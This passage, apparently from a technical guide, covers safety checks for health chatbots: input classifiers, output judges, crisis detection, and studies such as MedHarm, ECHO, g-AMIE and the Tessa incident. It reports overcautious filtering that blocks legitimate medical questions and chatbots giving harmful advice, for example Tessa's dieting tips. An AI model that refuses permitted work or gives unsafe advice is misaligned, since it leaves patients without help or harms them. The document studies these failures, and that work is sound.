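The middle range works only if the check reads the user's reply together with the original message. If the worker answers "no, not yet", those words alone would score close to zero, and the conversation would continue as normal. A dizzy person may not be able to wait for human review.

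No method of choosing the thresholds is neutral. Sato and colleagues used a single threshold and picked the value with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of either one the same weight. The invented check from earlier screened 100 messages, first with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then, at a lower threshold, with 95% and 75%. The index is 0.70 both times, but the first setting misses four of the 20 dangerous messages and the second misses one. A builder who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm needs a different measure.

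Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI warns developers that it keeps upgrading its moderation model, so they may need to recalibrate policies based on its scores.

### ECHO's staged design

ECHO combines a classifier with rules that need little computation, and gives a different reply for each kind of risk. It keeps track of medicines, appointments and symptoms, and can run entirely on the user's own computer.

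ECHO first runs three pattern checks on every message, one for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, one for explicit signs of crisis, and one for requests unrelated to health, such as finance or writing code. The crisis check requires a combination of terms, which should reduce false matches on ordinary medical vocabulary. A message that matches any check never reaches the language model. For a crisis match, ECHO shows the patient's stored emergency contacts. For the others, it gives a short refusal, so it could easily turn away a patient asking how to pay a hospital bill.

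The remaining messages go to a classifier that assigns one of nine classes and a label of safe or unsafe.

| Class | What ECHO does |
|---|---|
| Self-harm risk | Shows the stored emergency contacts and a few words of support |
| Acute medical risk | Tells the user to get emergency help at once |
| Harmful treatment | Suggests asking a doctor |
| Manipulation | Gives a general refusal without explaining why |
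| General question, medication, mild emotional stress, chronic condition, non-acute injury | If labeled safe, passes the message and its class to the language model |

The classifier is a graph neural network, which judges a message partly by its neighbors, meaning similar messages in the training data. It converts the message into an embedding and compares it with 2,029 labeled training messages. In each of two rounds, it replaces the embedding with a mixture weighted 80% to the neighbors and 20% to the original. This pulls the message toward similar examples of the same class. A further step pushes it away from similar examples of a different class, which helps separate a routine question about a medicine from a dangerous one. During training, the researchers penalized missed unsafe messages especially heavily.

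Külçe and colleagues tested the classifier on 508 Turkish queries that were not in its training data and compared it with language models used as judges.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe queries caught | Safe queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO's classifier | 88.8% | 90.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 90.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.3% |
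| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 94.3% | 44.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B caught the most unsafe queries, but only because it also flagged more than half of the safe ones. ECHO's classifier best balanced catching unsafe queries with allowing safe ones, and it needs far less computing power than the larger models. The comparison favors it somewhat, since it was trained on queries from the same collection, while the language models were given no examples. The graph improved results only modestly, as a plain classifier without it caught 85.8% of unsafe queries and allowed 89.0% of safe ones.

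ECHO's classifier still missed about one unsafe query in eleven and stopped about one safe query in eight. In the missed queries, users had typically phrased serious problems as routine questions. This is worrying in a health product because a patient who doesn't realize that a symptom is serious will naturally ask about it in a routine way. The graph helped when the training set contained something similar to the query, but not with rare descriptions of symptoms.

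### A benchmark of high-risk medical queries

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested four widely available filters on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds selected and rewrote them. There are 110 in each of ten categories:

- slow poisoning
- covert poisoning
- deliberate overdose
- lethal drug interactions
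- suicide and euthanasia
- illegal organ removal
- drug abuse and dependence
- chemical and biological weapons
- drug-facilitated sexual assault
- harm to pregnant women and fetuses

The researchers ran each filter on these queries and on 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams.

| Filter | Dangerous queries caught | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 98.6% | 7.4% |
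| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (IBM) | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives lower false-alarm rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's classifier. The paper's counts of blocked queries also imply different block rates of 94.9% for ShieldGemma and 96.6% for Granite Guardian. These discrepancies make it hard to say which of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian is best, but they are far too small to explain the gap between those three and OpenAI's classifier.

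The low false-alarm rate of OpenAI's classifier is especially valuable if dangerous messages are rare. If one message in a thousand were as dangerous as these queries, Llama Guard at the rates in the table would block about 75 harmless messages for every dangerous one. OpenAI's classifier would block about four, but would let more than half of the dangerous ones through. Exam questions are not typical of what patients write, so the real ratios could be quite different.

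The researchers also tested each filter together with a chatbot model. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the dangerous queries and scored 96.2% on "safe helpfulness", which measures how well an answer withholds harmful details while still giving useful guidance. When Llama Guard screened the queries first, unsafe answers fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3%. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe answers and replaced roughly a thousand helpful ones with a standard refusal.

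ShieldGemma caused almost the same collapse, and both filters caused it with every model tested, so the researchers call the problem a "systemic limitation of input-only filtering" and not a fault of one product. A filter that blocks a message before the model answers also prevents the model from refusing well, for example by explaining a general safety principle or suggesting that the user see a doctor.

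The conclusion is sound for filters that always send the same refusal. ECHO's separate replies for different risks might recover some of the lost helpfulness, but MedHarm did not test that design. A prepared reply also cannot respond to the details of a message. How useful a filter is also depends on the model behind it. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the queries without a filter and 0.1% with Llama Guard, a reduction that does much more to justify the lost helpfulness.

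A filter's catch rate can also exaggerate how much it reduces unsafe answers. OpenAI's classifier blocked 46% of the queries, but unsafe answers from the model Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 20.7% to 18.5%. The model must have been able to handle most of the blocked queries safely anyway.

MedHarm mainly covers requests for help causing serious harm, often to other people. A filter that does well on it could still let through a patient's question about doubling a heart medicine.

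### How many mental health chatbots use such filters

Many mental health chatbots have no separate check on what users write. Olisaeloka and colleagues' review of 21 chatbots describes a filter, risk classifier or similar safety layer for about six: Woebot, Therabot, Emohaa, Limbic Care, Clare R and a personal assistant tested in Belgium. The Belgian system uses ChatGPT for low-risk conversations but bypasses it when another program detects a high-risk topic.

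Clare R uses a separate model to filter both users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Its developers deliberately made this model flag too much, and human moderators review what it flags. This is like setting t_lo very low in the two-threshold rule, so that many more messages go to review. The moderators handle most of the false alarms, which is better for users than a refusal, but the product will need enough moderators as it grows.

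### Harmless questions with harmful answers

Even a perfect input check would not protect every user, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 222 ordinary questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", in late 2024. Physicians judged between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. When the researchers asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby, although infants under six months should not drink water.

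Newer chatbots have the same problem. In July 2026, Gu, Gong and colleagues asked five consumer chatbots 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes (*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, 2026). Reviewers rated 28 of the 300 answers (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and every chatbot gave at least one. An answer counted as unsafe if, for example, it advised someone with a numb foot to soak it in warm water, which can cause a burn the person doesn't feel.

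An input check should give the question about the constipated child a very low risk score, and the two-threshold rule would let it through without a follow-up question about the child's age. The dangerous advice first appeared in the model's answer. A check strict enough to block that question would also block most of what parents ask about their children's health.

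## Checking the answer before the user sees it

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, took the chatbot Tessa off its website because it had given weight-loss advice to people worried about eating disorders. Researchers at several universities had built Tessa to lead users through a program on body image, using replies that psychologists and psychiatrists had written in advance. The company Cass ran the software.

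| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA puts Tessa on its website, alongside a helpline staffed by people |
| Later in 2022 | Cass adds generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa |
| March 31, 2023 | NEDA tells helpline staff, who have just formed a union, that the helpline will close |
| May 29, 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, an activist, publishes dieting advice she got from Tessa |
| May 30, 2023 | NEDA suspends Tessa |

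The date of the upgrade comes from NEDA's account, as reported in Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*. The other dates come from Reddy and Reddy.

The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) describes screenshots in which Tessa told Maxwell to track her calories and weigh herself every day. Doctors told the newspaper that Tessa's advice could be safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with anorexia. A general-purpose filter would therefore have been unlikely to block it.

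An input check might not have helped either. In Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, the psychologist Alexis Conason recalls telling Tessa that she hated her body and wanted help, the kind of message Tessa was meant to answer. Tessa replied with advice on healthy weight loss.

### Was Tessa scripted or generative?

Early accounts describe Tessa as purely scripted. In a statement published in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and blamed a hack. Reddy and Reddy still called Tessa a scripted flow in 2025.

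Later evidence contradicts this. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, at first would not say whether Tessa had generative features, but then told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022, according to The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had not consulted NEDA about the change. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's development, read Maxwell's conversation and thought some "ChatGPT-like functionality" had produced the replies.

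Tessa began as a scripted chatbot but had a generative component by the time it gave the advice. That component is the most likely source of the advice, although NEDA confirmed finding an underlying problem without saying what it was.

The original Tessa was not entirely safe, even though its replies were prewritten. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) point out in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that even this early version used an AI algorithm to deliver its replies. When one user wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa told them to keep recognizing their great qualities. The sentence was harmless in itself but badly wrong as a reply, so an output check needs to cover the user's message as well.

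Sharp and colleagues also warn that findings from one version of a chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade. Tessa's clinical trial had tested the closed system. If NEDA had run its own check outside Cass's software, it would have kept working after the upgrade, even if nobody had told NEDA about the change.

The check would have had to find a rare failure. According to Thompson, Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the last weekend. A check that caught all 25 but wrongly stopped 1% of the rest would have withheld about 250 harmless messages, ten for every unhealthy one.

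### The parts of an output check

An output check starts by holding back the chatbot's draft reply. In the design that Reddy and Reddy propose for products like Tessa, two tests run at the same time. An LLM judge checks the draft against the product's safety policy, while a fixed scan searches it for banned numbers and phrases, such as calorie targets and instructions to weigh oneself. The user sees the draft only if it passes both tests. If it fails either test or either result is uncertain, the user gets a standard refusal or the case goes to a person.

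As with input checks, the judge can account for meaning, while the scan is more predictable. A reply that warns against a dangerously low calorie target contains the same number as a reply that recommends it, so a scan would stop both.

The builder also has to decide what happens when the check breaks, for example because the judge takes too long or returns a verdict that the software can't read. The system can either show the answer anyway, which is called failing open, or withhold any answer the check hasn't approved, which is called failing closed. Failing closed keeps unchecked answers from reaching users, but it also leaves someone who urgently needs help without an answer, so the builder should prepare a fixed message that tells users where else to turn.

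### The experiment based on Tessa

Reddy and Reddy tested several arrangements on a simulated eating disorder chatbot. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 prompts, 50 of them requests for dieting content that would be unsafe for the chatbot's users and 50 harmless. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, wrote the answers and also served as the judge. The time and text columns compare each arrangement with the baseline, where "text" means all the tokens the model reads and writes.

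| Arrangement | Unsafe prompts blocked (of 50) | Time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with no safety rules | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the input | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input judge | 50 (47 in the paper's text) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Output judge | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Single call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Input and output judges | 50 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
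| Strict prompt, keywords and both judges | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

In the single-call arrangement, the model writes an answer and then judges whether it is safe, so that it can take the whole answer into account. Software discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable. If the model recognizes a harmful request at the start, it can return only a verdict. A single call processes less text than using a separate judge, which would have to read the policy and the conversation again.

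The paper's text and table give figures for the input judge that differ by three prompts. According to the text, the judge missed three prompts because the harm was in the answer rather than the question. The difference matters because such cases are the main argument for checking answers. If the table is right, those misses did not happen, and the experiment gives no evidence that an output judge catches more than an input judge.

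The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. Reddy and Reddy ran the 50 harmless prompts but published no false-alarm rate, and a judge that blocked everything would also have scored 50 out of 50. They counted how many prompts were blocked rather than how many answers were harmful, so some of the 48 prompts that got past the baseline may have received harmless replies. Even if the judge works as described, blocking 50 out of 50 prompts is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%.

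The prompts were synthetic and mostly clear-cut, unlike Conason's message to Tessa. A larger model would probably have followed the strict system prompt far more often than Gemma did. The experiment supports adding a check after generation when the main model is weak, but it cannot show how well the check would work for real users.

### Rewriting the draft instead of refusing

A refusal discards the useful parts of a draft along with the harmful sentence. g-AMIE, the experimental Google system that interviews patients for a doctor, rewrites the draft instead.

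g-AMIE splits the work between three agents, meaning programs that each give a language model a separate job. The dialogue agent conducts the interview, the guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient does, and a third agent writes up the case for the doctor afterwards. Vedadi and colleagues had instructed the dialogue agent not to give individualized advice. They did not rely on that instruction alone, because worried patients may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

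When the guardrail agent finds individualized advice, it revises the reply, at most three times per turn to limit the delay. For example, it might turn a draft that names a likely diagnosis and recommends a scan into a question about when the pain gets worse. Its prompt defines individualized advice in detail and includes many examples. The researchers refined the prompt using earlier conversations in which medical students had marked such advice.

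A system that limits how many times it can redraft an answer needs a rule for when the last draft still fails the check. A system that fails closed would send a fixed reply instead.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, who were told to ask questions, including about their diagnosis. Two groups of clinicians conducted the same interviews under the same rule against individualized advice, and independent physicians then read the transcripts. g-AMIE avoided individualized advice in 90.0% of consultations. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided it in 91.7%, one consultation more, and primary care physicians in 71.7%.

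The physicians' lower score is weak evidence against them, because giving advice is a normal part of their work and the rule was new to them. The researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

Six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations contained individualized advice even though the guardrail agent had checked every reply. In most of those six, the raters found only one instance. The study did not compare g-AMIE with and without the guardrail agent in these consultations, so it doesn't show how many instances the agent prevented. Withholding advice did not appear to weaken the interviews. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians.

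### The design record of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services. It is not a health product, but the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has published its reasons for adding an output check. According to GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), testers who tried to make the chatbot misbehave had found problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewriting the prompt. GDS considered three designs for the check.

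| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call to a judge for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive and more likely to hit usage limits |
| One call covering all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned on examples | Accurate and tailored to the product | Needs a large training set and later retraining |

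GDS chose one call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a pilot. It planned to watch false alarms especially closely because they would make the chatbot less useful. GDS was willing to accept missed violations at that stage because the pilot was closed. Developers of a health chatbot open to the public could not make the same compromise.

By April 2026, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, GOV.UK Chat had an input check for attempts to override its instructions, and a judge checked the answer against all the content rules together. The code is public, but the prompts are private because, as GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains, access to them would give an attacker a significant advantage. Keeping them private also prevents outsiders from examining the wording of the rules.

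GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the accuracy score for answers rose from 76% to 90%, which GDS credits to better models and the work of its data scientists. The chatbot's output check looks for prohibited content, such as personal data, help with illegal acts or political rhetoric, so an answer whose only fault is a wrong deadline would probably pass.

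### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Streaming shows users the answer while the model is still writing it. This makes an output check much harder, because a judge that needs the whole answer can't approve any of it until the model has finished.

The simplest solution is to hold back the whole answer until the check finishes. If an answer takes eight seconds to write and two to check, the user looks at an empty screen for ten seconds. GOV.UK Chat's answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which users found too slow, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*. The article attributes the slowdown to more powerful models and does not report how much of it came from the output check.

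GDS is considering streaming, but *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026) reports that the team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

A builder can also check the answer in pieces and release each one as it passes. This shortens the user's wait, but the judge has to evaluate each piece without the text that follows. "Take both tablets tonight" is dangerous advice for many medicines, yet the next sentence might explain that it applies only to a medicine the user doesn't take. Pieces that are harmless on their own can also add up to a harmful plan.

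Fixed scans suit streaming better because they are fast and need only a few words at a time. They still have to hold back a short stretch of text, since a number may arrive before the unit that identifies it as a dose.

Another option is to stream the answer as it is generated and stop when a check finds a problem. Reddy and Reddy recommend halting generation at the first sign of failure, but the user may already have read the harmful part. Deleting it from the screen doesn't undo that, and someone who sees a sentence vanish may wonder what was wrong with it. This approach limits exposure to harmful text but doesn't fail closed.

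The single-call design cannot stream safely because its verdict comes after the answer. Users would therefore notice the whole answer appearing all at once, a change not reflected in the small amount of time the design adds.

For a health chatbot, a sensible compromise is to stream general explanations but hold back any answer that mentions a dose, a treatment decision or self-harm until a judge has checked the whole answer. The software would have to recognize those answers early, and an input check could help by flagging questions likely to lead to them.

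### Rules written by clinicians

Nobody can see exactly how an LLM judge gets from its written policy to a verdict. Lyu and colleagues built a system that makes this step visible by using ordinary software to apply four rules for mental health chatbots to a list of facts about each exchange. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology agreed on the rules.

| Rule applies when | The reply must | If it does not |
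|---|---|---|
| The user may be in crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm | Include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers | Replace it with a message that includes crisis resources |
| Distress or impairment is moderate or worse, or the user may be in crisis | Suggest a licensed professional | Keep it and add a referral |
| The reply names a medicine | Give no dose or instruction for taking it | Replace it |
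| The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating | Give no numerical target and not approve of the behavior | Replace it |

The last rule covers the kind of advice that Tessa gave.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first supplies 15 facts by answering questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the reply names a medicine. An exact text search supplies the sixteenth fact, whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The software then works out how severe the case is and applies the four rules. Finally, it returns a verdict with the rules and facts behind it.

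A case is a crisis if the message contains any of four warning signs: an indication of harm to oneself or others, a certain kind of acute distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantity. Otherwise, its severity is the higher of its distress and impairment ratings, each of which is none, mild, moderate or high.

The formula would give an odd result for the user who forgot a blood pressure tablet and asked whether to take two. "Yes, take both tonight" would pass the medication rule because it doesn't name a medicine. But the software could treat the question as a crisis because it is about medication quantity. It would then replace any reply without a crisis number, even a sensible one that sent the user to a pharmacist. Such caution is easier to defend in a mental health chatbot, the kind the clinicians had in mind.

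The researchers used a program called a solver to prove that the rules had seven intended properties, for example that severity is never lower than either distress or impairment. They also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts to confirm that each leads to exactly one outcome. These proofs cover only the rules, so if the language model gets a fact wrong, the software will correctly apply the rules to the wrong fact.

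Lyu and colleagues compared the rule-based system with an LLM judge that used the same model and the same written rules, on 294 exchanges with five chatbot models. The two reached the same outcome in only 35.4% of the exchanges. The judge blocked four of 50 replies in plainly benign exchanges, while the rule-based system blocked 22. Each missed two of 13 violations of the crisis rule, a sample too small to show which is safer. The rule-based system was also slower, taking about 14 seconds per exchange compared with four for the judge.

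The judge also made errors. It reported 106 violations of the rule against numerical targets and approval of harmful behavior, but when the researchers checked 20 at random, 19 contained neither. When they let the judge write out its reasons, the 106 fell to 35, so a judge that returns only a short verdict may be faster but less accurate.

Much of the rule-based system's overblocking comes from how it fails closed. When the language model can't determine a fact, the software assumes the more cautious value. It treats an unclear warning sign as present, an unclear level of distress as high, and an unclear topic as self-harm. The researchers measured the cost on 500 borderline health prompts from a benchmark designed to detect unnecessary refusals:

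- 56 replies passed unchanged.
- 364 gained a referral, 359 of them because the model could not determine the level of distress or impairment.
- The software replaced the other 80.

If the check had ignored undetermined facts, it would have passed 471 replies unchanged and replaced 24. Sending every exchange with an undetermined fact to a person would have required 431 reviews. The clinicians saw these figures and kept the cautious setting, though the researchers have no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

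The share of replaced replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% after a revision of the rules and questions. Because the system records its facts, the researchers could apply the new rules to the old facts, and only one of the 500 outcomes changed. The increase came mainly from new wording in the questions to the language model, which left it unable to classify some cases of distress. A builder using an ordinary judge would have seen more refusals but would have had no such record to search.

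Clinical judgment was also hard to define. The two clinicians agreed on whether the crisis rule was relevant in 80 of 94 messages. One uncertainty was whether self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number. One clinician decided in writing that it should, but others might have decided differently. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users, which is fair because the system leaves only one in nine borderline replies alone. The rules are still useful because other clinicians can read them and change any they disagree with.

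### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Reddy and Reddy advise builders to choose a judge from a different model family, or at least to prompt it differently. In their own experiment, they used the same Gemma model to write and judge answers, to save computing power and make it easier to repeat. g-AMIE's dialogue and guardrail agents also run on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

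A judge model that screens a chatbot's answers may miss more of the harmful ones if both models were trained on the same data. Suppose a chatbot writes 20 harmful answers in every 1,000, and its judge misses 10% of harmful answers in general. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, two harmful answers reach users. But if the chatbot gives bad dieting advice because its training data presented that advice as healthy, a judge trained on the same data may approve it for the same reason. If the judge misses 60% of this chatbot's harmful answers, 12 reach users. Testing the judge only on other models' harmful answers would not reveal this problem, so the test should include harmful answers from the chatbot itself.

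The size of this effect in health chatbots is uncertain. Reddy and Reddy did not try a judge from another family for comparison. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the task also matters. The same Llama model could find a crisis number when asked a factual question, but often required one anyway when acting as a judge. Changing the question may therefore remove some errors even if the model stays the same. The single-call design offers less of this protection because the model gives its verdict in the same response as the answer.

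Changing the question did not remove every error. In one group of exchanges, Llama missed three numerical targets both when it acted as a judge and when it supplied facts for the rules. A fixed scan for numbers might have caught them.

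## Detecting a crisis in what the user writes

An output check examines only the chatbot's replies, so a product has to check the user's messages to find out whether the user is in danger. The usual tool is a crisis classifier, an input check that looks for crisis content.

### What the classifier has to tell apart

Suppose five people mention suicide to the same chatbot in one evening:

- A man writes that he intends to end his life tonight.
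- A woman who survived an attempt ten years ago asks whether she must mention it when she applies for life insurance.
- A father has found a worrying note in his daughter's room and asks what to say to her.
- A novelist wants help with a scene in which a widow learns how her husband died.
- A nursing student asks how suicide rates differ between countries.

A keyword list would flag all five. Only the first writer is clearly in danger, but the father also needs help that evening. He needs advice on supporting his daughter, not a message that assumes he wants to harm himself. People can also move from one group to another. If the woman adds that the anniversary has brought the thoughts back, she is describing current thoughts as well as past ones.

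Software cannot verify why the novelist or the student is asking, so it has to rely on the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that signs of distress in an earlier, separate conversation can also change what a request means. A model now writes short factual notes about such signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT may occasionally rely on a mistaken note in a later conversation.

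*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) turned some of these distinctions into written rules. Mental health professionals labeled Reddit posts, marking each crisis as ongoing or past. They called suicidal thoughts active if the post mentioned intent, a method or preparation, and passive if it expressed only a wish to die. They labeled only what writers said about themselves, so they would not have labeled the father's message.

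Language models often misapplied these rules. In one post, a writer described bad reactions to several medicines and briefly mentioned having once been afraid of self-harm. The clinicians saw no crisis, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both labeled the post as past self-harm. In another post, GPT-5 mislabeled a passive wish to die as active suicidal thoughts.

General moderation models also have trouble telling degrees of risk apart. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: no personal risk (which includes worry about someone else), passive thoughts, active thoughts with signs of planning, and a recent or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation model separated the two more severe levels from the two milder ones fairly well. But it put 69 of the 123 posts with signs of planning, and 21 of the 54 with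 passive thoughts, in the attempt level. A product that based its response on the model's levels would treat many people as emergencies when they were not.

The method may be partly at fault, since the moderation model returns only scores and the researchers chose the cut-offs between levels by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with the psychiatrist's definitions, graded the posts more accurately than the moderation model did. The psychiatrist also wrote the prompt and the labels, which gave the prompted models an advantage.

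### Why clinicians find it hard

Developers test crisis classifiers against clinicians' judgments, but clinicians are not good at predicting suicide attempts. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,818 patients who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. Each patient's clinician estimated how likely an attempt was within one month and within six. The researchers scored the predictions by how often they ranked a patient who later made an attempt above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.50 and perfect prediction 1.00. Clinicians scored 0.67 at one month and 0.60 at six. A questionnaire that patients filled in on a tablet did better, at 0.76 and 0.77.

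Those clinicians had met the patient and could read the medical record, while a chatbot has only text. But a crisis classifier has an easier task, because it has to recognize what a message expresses rather than predict what the writer will do next month.

Clinicians agree much better on what a message expresses. When two more psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts in Krishnan and colleagues' study, no two ratings of a post were more than one level apart. Byun and colleagues measured agreement on 60 posts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 1.00 for current active suicidal thoughts, 0.92 for current passive ones and about zero for past ones. Very few posts fell into the past categories, so one or two disagreements could explain the low figures, but the figures also fit clinicians' general difficulty deciding when an episode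 is over.

Clinicians can disagree about how a chatbot should respond. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental health messages. Their agreement was poor throughout and worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities, such as putting safety above all else or keeping the person engaged. Clinicians working with OpenAI agreed on 71–77% of the answers they rated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that clinicians were generally consistent when they rated simulated conversations with a shared rubric. Poor agreement is therefore not inevitable, although the three psychiatrists had a rubric too.

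Clinicians' labels are a reasonable standard for whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts, but a classifier that matches them perfectly could still be poor at predicting who will attempt suicide.

### The Verily filter study

Verily, a health technology company, built an LLM judge specifically to filter for mental health crises. It first detects whether a message shows a crisis and then classifies the type. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared the filter with OpenAI's moderation model and a safety classifier from NVIDIA in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*.

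The main test used 1,800 messages written by language models. Half were about crises involving suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, substance misuse or violence toward others, and half were about everyday health matters such as appointments, bills and lab results. The second test used 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, all written by people, from a public NVIDIA dataset. Clinicians checked the labels in both sets.

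| Filter | Simulated messages: sensitivity | Simulated messages: specificity | NVIDIA dataset: sensitivity | NVIDIA dataset: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On the simulated messages, Verily's filter missed nine of 900 crises and OpenAI's model missed 523. But these messages were easier to sort than much of what a chatbot receives. About nine in ten crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the two clinicians who labeled the messages agreed almost perfectly, which also suggests that few cases were borderline. The harmless messages concerned ordinary health care, so the test did not measure whether the filter would raise a false alarm over the woman's old attempt or the novelist's scene.

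The comparison also put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage, because it was not designed to detect several of these crises. It flagged only 10% of the messages about neglect and 21% of those about psychosis. It did better on suicide (68%) and self-harm (70%), which it is meant to detect, but still missed almost a third of those messages.

The gap narrowed on the NVIDIA dataset, partly because all its crisis messages concerned suicide and self-harm. Verily's filter still missed the fewest crisis messages, seven compared with 37 for NVIDIA's classifier and 47 for OpenAI's. It also raised the most false alarms, 56 compared with 45 and 40, though differences that small could be due to chance. NVIDIA's classifier had an advantage because NVIDIA had used some of the messages to train it.

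Verily paid for the study. Eight of the nine authors, including both clinicians who labeled the simulated messages, work for Verily and own shares in it. The results on the NVIDIA dataset are therefore a better guide to how the filter handles unfamiliar messages. The filter wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless messages in that dataset, compared with 0.8% of those in the simulated set.

### Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

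Half the messages in both tests were crises. In a real product, almost all messages are harmless, and this changes what an alarm means even if the filter works exactly as well as it did in the test. With prevalence as the share of messages that are crises, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

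The table applies the formula to a million messages, using the Verily filter's sensitivity of 0.990 and specificity of 0.992.

| Share of messages that are crises | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 200 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 7,992 | 11% |
| 0.05% | 495 | 5 | 7,996 | 6% |

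The filter catches 99% of crises in every row. As crises become rarer, it has fewer to catch, while the number of false alarms barely changes after the first row because nearly all the messages are harmless.

At low prevalence, the positive predictive value depends heavily on small differences in specificity. The specificity of 0.992 is based on only seven false alarms, and the data are compatible with values from 0.984 to 0.996. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that range would put the positive predictive value between 6% and 20%. The filter's results on the NVIDIA dataset would put it below 1%. Based on its results on the simulated messages, OpenAI's moderation model would reach about 30%, but only by missing more than half of the crises.

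OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, shown in the last row of the table, a reviewer would read about 17 flagged messages to find one real case. OpenAI warns that its estimate could change materially because such conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

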